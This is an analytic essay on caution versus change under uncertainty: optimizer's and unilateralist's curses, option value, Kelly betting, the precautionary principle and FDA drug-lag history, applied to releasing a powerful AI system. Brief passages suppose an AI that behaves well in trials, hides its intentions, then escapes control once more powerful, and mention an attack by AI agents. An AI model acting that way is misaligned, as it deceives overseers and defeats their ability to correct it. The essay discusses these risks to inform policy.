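A person who knows nothing about watches and pushes a screwdriver into a running one is far more likely to break it than to improve it, because a complicated thing can work badly in many more ways than it can work well. This argument doesn't assume that the watch's design is wise.

The biologist Ronald Fisher turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1930. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*. Each trait of an organism, such as height or fur thickness, is one dimension of a space, and one point in that space is the best combination of traits. The organism's fitness falls as it gets farther from that point. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction, and it helps only if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

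With two traits, we can draw a circle that is centred on the best point and passes through the organism. A mutation helps if it lands inside the circle. For a tiny step, the edge of the circle is almost a straight line, so nearly half of all directions lead inside. A step longer than the circle's diameter always lands outside. Extra traits lower the chance that a mutation helps, because most directions then lead sideways, and a sideways step takes the organism further from the best point. For an organism with 25 traits, a step one-tenth as long as its distance from the best point has about a 40 per cent chance of helping. The chance falls to about 11 per cent if the step is half that distance, and to around half of 1 per cent if it is the whole distance.

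People design new technologies to do some good, but nobody chooses their side effects, which are therefore more like random mutations. If Fisher's model is a fair guide, we should expect large side effects on a well-adjusted system to be mostly bad, and small ones to be nearly as likely to help as to harm. This supports default caution more than the symmetrical case of the hundred side effects does, but it depends on the system being well adjusted to begin with. If the organism starts four times further from the best point, the step that had a 0.5 per cent chance of helping has a chance of about 27 per cent. So someone who thinks the present world is in a bad state should worry less about disturbing it.

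Software companies have tested how often deliberate changes improve a product that already works, by showing a new feature to randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else. Dmitriev (2016) reports that about a third of ideas tested at Microsoft had a significant positive effect, a third made no significant difference and a third had a significant negative effect. Bing (2013) reports a lower success rate for Microsoft's search engine, because engineers had already optimised it. According to figures cited by Kohavi and colleagues (2012), Google ran about 12,000 such experiments in 2009, and about 10 per cent of them led to changes in its business.

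The results are rather humbling, since all these ideas came from people who knew the product and were trying to improve it. The companies still kept testing, because a bad idea annoys a small share of users until the company withdraws it, while a good one can stay in the product for years.

A changing environment weakens the argument from well-adjusted systems. Once the villagers have piped water, the rule about the pit is worth much less. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, studied what happens when the best combination of traits shifts steadily. In the classical model, complex organisms adapt through smaller steps than simple ones do, but when the best combination moves, they adapt through larger steps. In some simulations, the environment changed too fast and the population died out. A society whose climate, neighbours or diseases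 are changing quickly may be in a similar position, in which case keeping its old arrangements is also risky.

Small steps also have a drawback. Parks and colleagues explain that a population that only moves uphill can get stuck on a local optimum. The same could happen to a society that accepted only small reforms that succeeded immediately. But we cannot tell from the model whether a higher peak exists or where it is, so the model gives no reason to jump at random.

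### Plans that look too good

Besides failing to foresee some effects, people may be too hopeful about the ones they do foresee, even if each estimate is honest and unbiased.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed why in a 2006 paper on what they called the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Someone compares three options that are all worth zero, and each of her estimates has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 0.85 on average, but she gets nothing. Each estimate is unbiased, but by picking the highest she tends to pick the one with the most favorable error. If she compared ten such options, her average disappointment would be about 1.54.

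The problem shrinks when one option really is much better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler 2007) fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, for example, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published. The decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, so she often chooses correctly but still misjudges how much she will gain.

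Waiting is also an option, and if it looks best, its estimated value is probably too high as well. The optimizer's curse counts against change mainly because people usually know the present better than the future. Estimates for new plans therefore contain larger errors, and a plan with a large error is more likely to look best by chance.

The remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what we would expect of such a plan before studying it. Let one unit stand for a thousand lives saved. Suppose that comparable changes have cost a thousand lives on average, so that the prior mean is −1, and that their true effects vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 1. The company's analysts estimate that a new plan will save five thousand lives, and their error has a standard deviation of 2. The weight to give their estimate is the variance of the true effects divided by that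 variance plus the variance of the error:

1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2

The corrected expectation starts from the prior mean and moves one-fifth of the way towards the estimate:

−1 + 0.2 × (5 − (−1)) = +0.2

The correction reduces the expected benefit from five thousand lives to two hundred. If the error were 3, the weight would be 0.1 and the corrected expectation would be −0.4, or four hundred lives lost, which would be a reason to reject the plan. The corrected expectation is zero when the error is about 2.24.

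Suppose the company doubles the size of the plan. Its analysts predict that it will save ten thousand lives, but they understand such a large change less well, and their error doubles to 4. With the same prior, the corrected expectation is about −0.35, so the larger plan should be refused even though the smaller one was worth trying.

That result assumes that the prior stays the same, which is questionable because larger changes tend to have larger effects. If the prior mean and the spread of true effects double too, the weight stays at 0.2 and the corrected expectation doubles to +0.4. So size counts against a plan only if forecasters' errors grow faster than the true effects. That claim needs an argument, though it is plausible when a change has no precedent, because analysts then have no past cases to check their methods against.

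The choice of prior mean matters even more. The table shows the corrected expectation of a plan with an estimated benefit of +5 under three prior means.

| Standard deviation of error | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 5 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

As the error in the estimate of a plan's value grows, the revised estimate approaches the prior mean. Ignorance of side effects can therefore make a promising plan look bad only to someone who already thought that such plans do harm on average. Someone with a prior mean of +1 would not reject the plan, however large the error.

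### What such changes usually achieve

The best-known evidence for a pessimistic prior comes from social policy. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, proposed that the expected result of evaluating any large social programme is no net effect. Retraining schemes had not raised earnings, most efforts to rehabilitate prisoners had not reduced reoffending, and most new teaching methods had hardly improved on the old ones. He added a "stainless steel law" that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. Evaluators using weak methods often credit a programme with the progress of people who would have done well without it.

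Rossi did not mean the laws to be exact, and in the same paper he listed exceptions such as old-age pensions and Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. He later found the paper embarrassing. Rossi (2003), in *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered*, admitted that he had based the laws on an impression from his reading, not on systematic data, and that nobody should take them seriously as stated. He still believed that most evaluations find little or no effect. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, also thinks the iron law is somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* cites a review of ten randomised trials of large US federal programmes, nine of which found weak or no positive effects.

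In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, Stevenson (2023) reviews more than fifty years of randomised trials in criminal justice, including trials of boot camps, therapy, job training and housing vouchers, and finds that most of the interventions had little lasting effect. She attributes this to stabilising forces that push people back towards the path they were already on. A man who leaves prison with a new qualification, for example, still has the same record, friends and neighbourhood. Small interventions rarely set off large and lasting changes, and those that succeed in one place usually fail elsewhere.

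These findings support a prior mean near zero, which is a good reason to distrust a reformer's promises, but they don't support a negative mean. If society tends to absorb a programme's intended effects, it will probably absorb many of its unintended ones too, so a critic who predicts disaster from a small reform deserves as much suspicion as the reformer. But Stevenson limits her claim mainly to interventions narrow enough for a trial. She says nobody can pilot a systemic reform before scaling it up, and predictions about its effects depend on heavily contested theories. An AI system that could change most people's work would be more like a systemic reform than a boot camp.

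Technology may also deserve a better prior than social policy. Rossi remarked that social programmes had produced nothing as effective as the smallpox vaccine. He also said, half seriously, that officials evaluate only the programmes likely to fail, because nobody tests the obvious successes. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, in large part because of new technology. Someone impressed by this record could reasonably start from a prior mean of +1 or higher.

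The good record has limits as evidence, though. It covers technologies as people adopted them, after engineers, regulators and frightened neighbours had stopped or changed some of the worst. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, a reader makes a similar point about the millennium bug, the fault that threatened computers when the date changed to 2000. Little went wrong, largely because programmers had believed the warnings and fixed the fault in advance. The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, and the record could not include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The record is a fair reason to expect good from the next medical device, but it is weaker evidence about something much more powerful than anything it covers.

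### When anyone can go ahead

The optimizer's curse arises when one person compares many plans. A related problem arises when many people consider the same plan and any of them can carry it out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. Austin thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

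In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone wants what is best for all, and nobody is biased. Suppose five companies have each built a similar AI system, and releasing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each company makes its own estimate, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the system if the estimate is positive. Any one company has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking release would be good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent. With twenty companies it is about 97 per cent. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, and its error is likely to be larger when there are more companies.

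A company that has decided to go ahead should therefore ask why the others have not. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious it should be if the true values of such projects are centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors in the companies' estimates. With two companies, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Since people are unlikely to do this calculation, Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler rules, such as holding a majority vote and accepting the result. In 1974, biologists similarly agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks together, and they settled on guidelines at a meeting the next year.

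The same reasoning can favour action. If all five companies have to agree before any of them may proceed, the most pessimistic one decides. When release has a true value of +1, there is again a 58 per cent chance that at least one company will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. So a new drug that needs the consent of several committees may face too much caution, while a virus recipe that any laboratory could publish faces too little. The rules in force determine which of these cases AI resembles. As long as every developer can release a system without anybody's permission, the curse is a reason for more caution than each would choose alone.

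Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The philosophers reply that we may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries were far too deferential, so a tendency towards rash action may have done some good by offsetting this. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so the same tendency may be more dangerous among them. The reply is reasonable but speculative, since nobody has counted how many mavericks were right and how many did damage.

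The model also assumes that the estimates are independent. Five companies that rely on the same tests could all miss the same danger, and a vote among them would not reveal it. The public would bear most of the harm and might judge the risk differently. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include everyone affected.

### Testing the change or leaving things alone

Most of these arguments recommend trying a change on a small scale. If one village moves its pit and its children fall ill, the villagers can move the pit back, and nine other villages can learn from the result. In Fisher's model, small steps are the most likely to help. A reader of *Chesterton's Missing Fence* observes that software engineers can easily try something and undo it. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) cites Burke as a precedent and hopes that people will design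 superintelligent AI to take a small step and then wait to see how others react.

The optimizer's curse is also an argument for trials. In the earlier example, an error of 2 reduced a promised benefit of +5 to +0.2. If a trial cut the error to 0.5 and the estimate stayed at +5, the corrected expectation would rise to +3.8. If the estimate dropped below about +0.25, the company would have good reason to abandon the plan. Forbidding the trial would leave the original error in place. Vital City's article on failed programmes reaches a similar conclusion from Rossi's evidence, and argues that finding one programme that works can be worth fifty attempts.

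The unilateralist's curse is different, because a trial can itself be the rash act. Austin's rabbits were a small trial, but they were dangerous because they multiplied and nobody could remove them. In such a case, the curse is a reason to do nothing, but only until the others who could have acted agree.

Ignorance supports inaction most strongly when three conditions hold: the change is large, there is good reason to expect such changes to do harm, and no trial would reveal the harm in time to undo it. Lending its system to three hospitals for a year would serve as a trial if the AI company could withdraw the system afterwards and if the dangers it fears would show up on a hospital ward. If the system could behave well there and still escape control once it had more power, the directors would learn a lot about its medical value from a good year, but very little about the chance of a catastrophe.

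## How should a loss that cannot be undone be weighed?

An irreversible loss deserves extra weight if people could learn about the danger by waiting. If the AI company's directors release their system, they may discover that it is dangerous too late to help. Holding it back lets them release it later if they learn that it is safe, although some patients will have died in the meantime. Economists have worked out how much being able to decide later is worth. A catastrophe is harder to weigh because it would also end every later choice.

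### The value of deciding later

Suppose a new technology will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.05, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. Someone who had to choose today between adopting it and refusing it forever should therefore adopt it. But suppose a year of research would show whether it will bring the gain or the loss. People could then adopt the technology only if it were safe, which is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, minus the loss from a year's delay. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 5.

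The difference of 5 is the option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, in a paper on whether to develop wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. If *B* is the net benefit of adopting the technology, and refusing it is worth zero, the option value in the simplest case is

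E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they learn *B* before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they must choose on the average. The first is never smaller, because people who know more can always do what they would have done anyway. Nobody needs to dislike risk for this to hold. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion while considering a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

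Option value is also a reason against permanent refusal, as an example in OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows. The owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or leave it standing. If he leaves it, his total payoff is 320 if he keeps a forest that proves valuable, 60 if he keeps one that proves ordinary, and 140 if he clears it later. If the forest is equally likely to prove valuable or ordinary, promising never to clear it is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230. Permanently banning a technology is the same mistake as promising never to clear the forest even if it proves ordinary.

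Research seldom settles a question completely. Suppose a year's research on the risky technology would detect the danger, if it exists, with probability *q*, and would never raise a false alarm. The option value then falls from 5 to 5*q*, so if the delay loses 2, waiting makes sense only if *q* is more than 0.4. If the research would reveal nothing, *q* is zero and the delay brings only a loss. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the research wrongly judged one safe technology in ten to be dangerous, the expected benefit lost would be 0.95.

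Both delaying a technology and releasing it can cause permanent losses, since people who die during a delay cannot be brought back. Defenders of default caution sometimes leave out these deaths when they say that we can always release a technology later but can never take it back. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on preventing warming may be impossible to recover, but so may whatever the warming destroys. The calculation should include permanent losses on both sides. An irreversible release differs from a delay because it also removes the chance to act on what people learn afterwards.

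Option value can be too small to change a decision. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter cites, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The directors therefore need to know what they would learn by waiting two years, and whether they could learn it faster by letting people use the system.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

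In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a technology's dangers simply as time passes. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

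Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical example, the initial probability is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the new technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

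Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. In their example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, every industry should have adopted it after about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, this should take almost 60 years.

The argument for adopting a technology more slowly when it improves faster has two parts. First, a more capable technology does more damage if people misuse it, so faster improvement makes it more harmful to be unable to stop using it. Second, faster improvement puts most of the benefits far in the future, so starting a little later gives up only a small share of them. If the technology would still be worth having after a disaster, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it faster.

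The argument that a short delay does little harm fits the model, in which the economy consists of one household that never dies, but it is less convincing for a patient with a year to live. The model therefore leaves out the losses that matter most to the argument that delay harms people, although they could be added.

The assumption about learning matters at least as much. The model assumes that people would discover the harmful uses just as quickly if no industry had adopted the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms appear only when people use the technology. Researchers can study in advance whether an AI tutor gives wrong answers, but they will find it harder to predict whether students will stop working, or how schools will change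 their exams in response.

An example shows the effect in Gans's two-period model. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but, with probability 0.35, also does damage of 30. The expected result in each period is 10 − 0.35 × 30, or −0.5, so a planner who could learn nothing about the damage would reject full use. But if full use in the first period would reveal any damage, and use could then stop, the planner should go ahead. She expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.65 × 10, or 6.5, in the second, ignoring any discount for the future.

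If people could not stop using the technology, full use would lose 0.5 in both periods. The planner should then try it on about half the economy, which gives her a fair chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it she cannot undo. This plan has an expected value of about 1. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

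| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and attacks on computer systems, which people would survive and could learn from. His argument for learning by doing does not extend to a catastrophe that comes without warning, because nobody would be left in control to apply the lesson.

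In practice people learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model of a regulator and a firm. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. It may know more about the technology than the regulator, and it is too willing to take risks because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how reckless it is.

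Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in.

1. The regulator works out how far she would scale up the technology at each date if she ran it herself, given what she knows by then.
2. She forbids the firm to go beyond that point and otherwise leaves it alone.
3. If the firm knows no more than she does, she does at least as well as she would by running the technology herself. No rule could guarantee her more than that.
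4. If the firm stays below the limit, it must have a reason to hold back. Since society has more to fear than the firm does, society gains from the firm's restraint too.

Of the rules with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But a cap cannot make anyone go faster, so it doesn't help when a firm is too cautious, for example because it fears lawsuits over a useful vaccine. Someone also still has to decide where to set the cap. A regulator who thinks catastrophe is very likely will set it near zero, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary will hardly need it.

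To choose between these models, we need to know how people would discover a particular danger. If an AI system gives bad medical advice, doctors will notice as they use it and can stop, so Gans's argument for early adoption applies. If researchers could find the flaw by studying the system in isolation, they should probably do that first. The hardest case is an irreversible danger that appears only when the system has a lot of power. Waiting alone would not reveal such a danger, and using the system might reveal it too late.

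Small failures can help if they come before large ones and have similar causes. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a famous 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal about AI and caused no significant harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed Amodei that September, was also a lesson from running the systems, but a less reassuring one.

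But a quiet year is good evidence only if a dangerous system would probably have misbehaved during it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the company's system is dangerous. If a dangerous system had a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving within the year, a quiet year reduces the probability that the system is dangerous to about 0.5 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, because it would probably hide its intentions, the probability falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Scott Alexander worries in Astral Codex Ten about the second kind of system, which would appear to work well while planning to do as much damage as it could.

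Delay can have value even if nobody learns how dangerous the present system is, because engineers may use the time to make it safer. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the value of delay then depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

### Betting everything

In an expected-value calculation, a large enough gain can justify any risk of a finite loss. Alexander objects that we should never stake everything on one gamble, however good the odds, which is why he makes an exception for AI.

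He starts with a gambler who has $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin toss at even money. She is slightly psychic and guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets everything every day, her average wealth after five days is about $7,600. But her chance of winning all five bets is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, so she has about a 76 per cent chance of being broke.

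The physicist John Kelly published a rule for such cases in 1956. At even money, a gambler should stake a fraction of her money equal to her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, which here is 0.75 − 0.25, or half. The table compares this stake with others. Long-run growth is the rate at which her money will almost certainly grow if she keeps betting for long enough.

| Share staked each day | Average wealth after five days | Chance of being broke by then | Long-run growth per bet |
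|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,276 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 50% | $3,052 | 0 | 14.0% |
| 90% | $6,410 | 0 | −9.0% |
| 100% | $7,594 | 76% | certain ruin |

Someone who stakes 90 per cent does very well on average but will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the long run. A few extraordinary winning streaks produce the high average.

Alexander compares most technologies to modest bets. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered from them. If we tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, he expects that a few people would die in accidents and everyone else would be safe and rich. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, where any one failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

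The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of even odds. If each of the ten technologies had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, we would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all. After a hundred such technologies, however, the chance of survival would be about 37 per cent, so a society that accepts each risk because it is small may still not last long.

The comparison with Kelly betting is weaker than it looks, because Kelly's rule maximises expected utility only for someone whose utility (a measure of how good an outcome is) is the logarithm of her wealth. Doubling her money is worth the same to her whether she has $1,000 or $1 million. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she will never accept any chance of losing everything. Someone who valued every dollar equally would bet everything each day and accept that she would probably end up broke.

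A person who treated human extinction as infinitely bad could hardly do anything. Alexander himself says the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he doesn't think anyone should have cancelled it. If we accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, we are treating it as a very large but finite loss, and we have to ask how probable it is, which we can't work out from Kelly's formula.

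The other justification for Kelly's rule is that, over enough bets, a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other share. This is true however the gambler values money. But it requires a long series of similar bets, and humanity may build its first superintelligence only once. In a single bet with a 75 per cent chance of winning, the person who stakes everything will probably end up richer than the one who stakes half.

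Still, Alexander is right that a gambler who loses everything loses more than the stake. If she goes broke on the first day, she also loses the profit she could have made on every later day. A catastrophe would likewise take away all the good that people might have done afterwards, including the chance to build the same technology more safely. A comparison of expected values should include this loss, and it can do so without assuming logarithmic utility.

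Kelly's rule also recommends betting less rather than not betting at all. For AI, this might mean limiting how capable systems become until people understand them, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. This would work only if reducing the stake also reduced the danger. Using half as many AI assistants in hospitals probably carries about half the risk, but a company building a superintelligence has no similar way to halve the stake.

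Refusing a technology is also risky, because other things could destroy us. Suppose some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, has a 0.2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year. Without AI, humanity would have about a 67 per cent chance of surviving the next 200 years. If AI carried a 20 per cent risk of destroying us but otherwise removed all the other dangers, building it would raise that chance to 80 per cent. Alexander accepts this much, and finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

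In that example, waiting may still be the better choice. Over ten years, the other dangers have about a 2 per cent chance of wiping us out. Waiting ten years would improve our chances of survival if it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to less than about 18 per cent. This calculation counts only whether humanity survives, and the choice would look different to someone who expects to die within those ten years.

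### The precautionary principle

Governments had rules for uncertain dangers long before the debate about AI. The best known is in the Rio Declaration, which countries adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. The declaration states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Under this rule, the weak form of the precautionary principle, a government should not wait for proof that a chemical is killing fish before acting. The rule calls for measures that are worth their cost, but it doesn't specify how much the government should do.

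According to an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the Cato Institute, the strong form covers more than serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof, so whoever wants to sell the chemical has to show that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. The AI company cannot prove that releasing its system is safe, or that withholding it is safe for the patients it might cure. If the company must avoid any action that might do serious harm, it can neither release the system nor withhold it.

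People who use the strong form of the precautionary principle rarely feel paralysed, because they usually notice only one of the risks. For example, they consider the harm a new chemical might do but overlook the malaria it might prevent. This resembles the omission bias that psychologists have found in decisions about vaccines.

Default caution avoids the paralysis because it puts the burden of proof only on the change. Its defenders justify this because people have survived existing conditions so far, but that reasoning fails for patients who are dying under those conditions.

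Several writers have tried to save the principle by narrowing it. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two limited versions. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. This is the option-value argument, and it has the same limits. He also thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense when a catastrophe is possible.

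In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) limit the principle to risks of ruin, by which they mean the total failure of a system. They argue that people should not take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They think this rule covers genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, because the harm from nuclear power is more limited and better understood.

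This restriction makes the principle much easier to follow, because a government can build a bridge or approve an ordinary drug without proving that nothing will go wrong. The restriction also gives a reason to treat AI differently from nuclear power, if AI really could cause a catastrophe. But much depends on deciding what could cause ruin, as the example of modified crops shows. Farmers had been growing such crops for almost twenty years when Taleb and colleagues wrote, and many scientists would say that they were no more dangerous than crops bred in the ordinary way. If suspicion is enough to trigger the rule, a determined critic can apply it to almost any technology.

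Option value gives a more moderate answer in such a case. The OECD chapter cites an economist who argued that postponing modified crops in Europe had some value. On that approach, the delay should end when the losses from waiting outweigh the value of further research, whereas on Taleb's it should continue until scientists are nearly certain that the crops are safe. Taleb's rule also gives no guidance when both options threaten ruin. For example, refusing AI might leave humanity exposed to an engineered plague that AI could have prevented, so either choice could lead to disaster.

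The philosopher Stephen Gardiner links precaution to a rule called maximin, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Maximin tells us to compare the worst outcomes of our options and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd. Somebody offered a coin toss that pays £1 million if she wins and costs £1 if she loses would have to refuse, because losing £1 is worse than losing nothing. Gardiner, following the political philosopher John Rawls, recommends maximin only under certain conditions:

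1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the best outcome they can guarantee.
3. The options they reject could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a technology just by imagining a disaster. The coin toss fails the other three conditions, because the odds are known, most people would care a great deal about winning £1 million, and anyone can bear to lose £1.

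The AI company's decision meets some of the conditions better than others. A director who has heard wildly different estimates from experts may think she has no reliable probabilities, and a catastrophe is surely unacceptable. But the gains include curing people who would otherwise die, and it would be strange to say they care little about that. A healthy person who is content with her life might accept the second condition, while her neighbour with cancer would not. Maximin also supports waiting only if the worst outcome of waiting is better than the worst outcome of release. If a rival might release an equally dangerous system in the meantime, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one option over the other.

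*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle fits our intuitions about clear cases. It proposes instead a collection of precautionary practices from navigation, which cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger versions of one principle. A captain might slow down in fog and also keep well away from rocks. This is a sensible picture of how careful people behave, but it doesn't tell the directors what to do when slowing down harms people.

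Buchak (2023) explains in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* that two people may focus on the worst case for different reasons. One may be averse to ambiguity, so when she cannot settle on a probability, she decides as if it were unfavourable. The other may be averse to risk, so she gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows how likely they are.

Adopting the technology that gains 10 or loses 100 has a positive expected value if the chance of the loss is below about 9 per cent. Suppose two directors think the chance is between 1 and 15 per cent. One is averse to ambiguity, so she assumes 15 per cent and votes against adoption. If research then establishes that the chance is 5 per cent, she changes her vote. The other is averse to risk, and he might treat that 5 per cent as if it were 10 and still vote against. More research into the size of the risk will not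 persuade him, so the company would have to reduce the risk or increase the benefit.

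## What have delay and haste cost in the past?

People have died both because governments held back useful technologies and because they let harmful ones spread. Any estimate of how many requires an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which economists call the counterfactual. This assumption is usually the weakest part of the estimate, and the largest death tolls in the debate tend to depend on the most doubtful counterfactuals.

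### New drugs

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year, Congress removed the time limit and also required proof that the drug worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas per year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

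Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that the drop left patients worse off, although Congress had wanted to keep useless drugs off the market. He found that patients lost far more by missing good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports, from his research, a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death.

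Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law by fitting an equation to the 15 years before it. The equation predicts the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after the law, it predicts about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies actually introduced. The weakness is that anything else that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962, such as a lack of easy discoveries, would look like an effect of the law. But a lack of easy discoveries would have affected Britain too, and Peltzman notes that the United States went from introducing slightly more new drugs than Britain to introducing about half as many.

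Critics of the FDA called this gap the "drug lag". The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain as a heart drug, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s, doctors discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other beta blockers did save many heart patients. The lag probably did kill Americans, but an estimate for a single drug can be badly wrong if some of its side effects are still unknown.

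In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues later estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and companies later withdrew as unsafe. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, this came to about 56,000 years of life. Few other studies measure the harms of delay and haste in the same unit. This one depends on the assumption that reviews would otherwise have stayed slow, but it uses real drugs rather than hypothetical ones.

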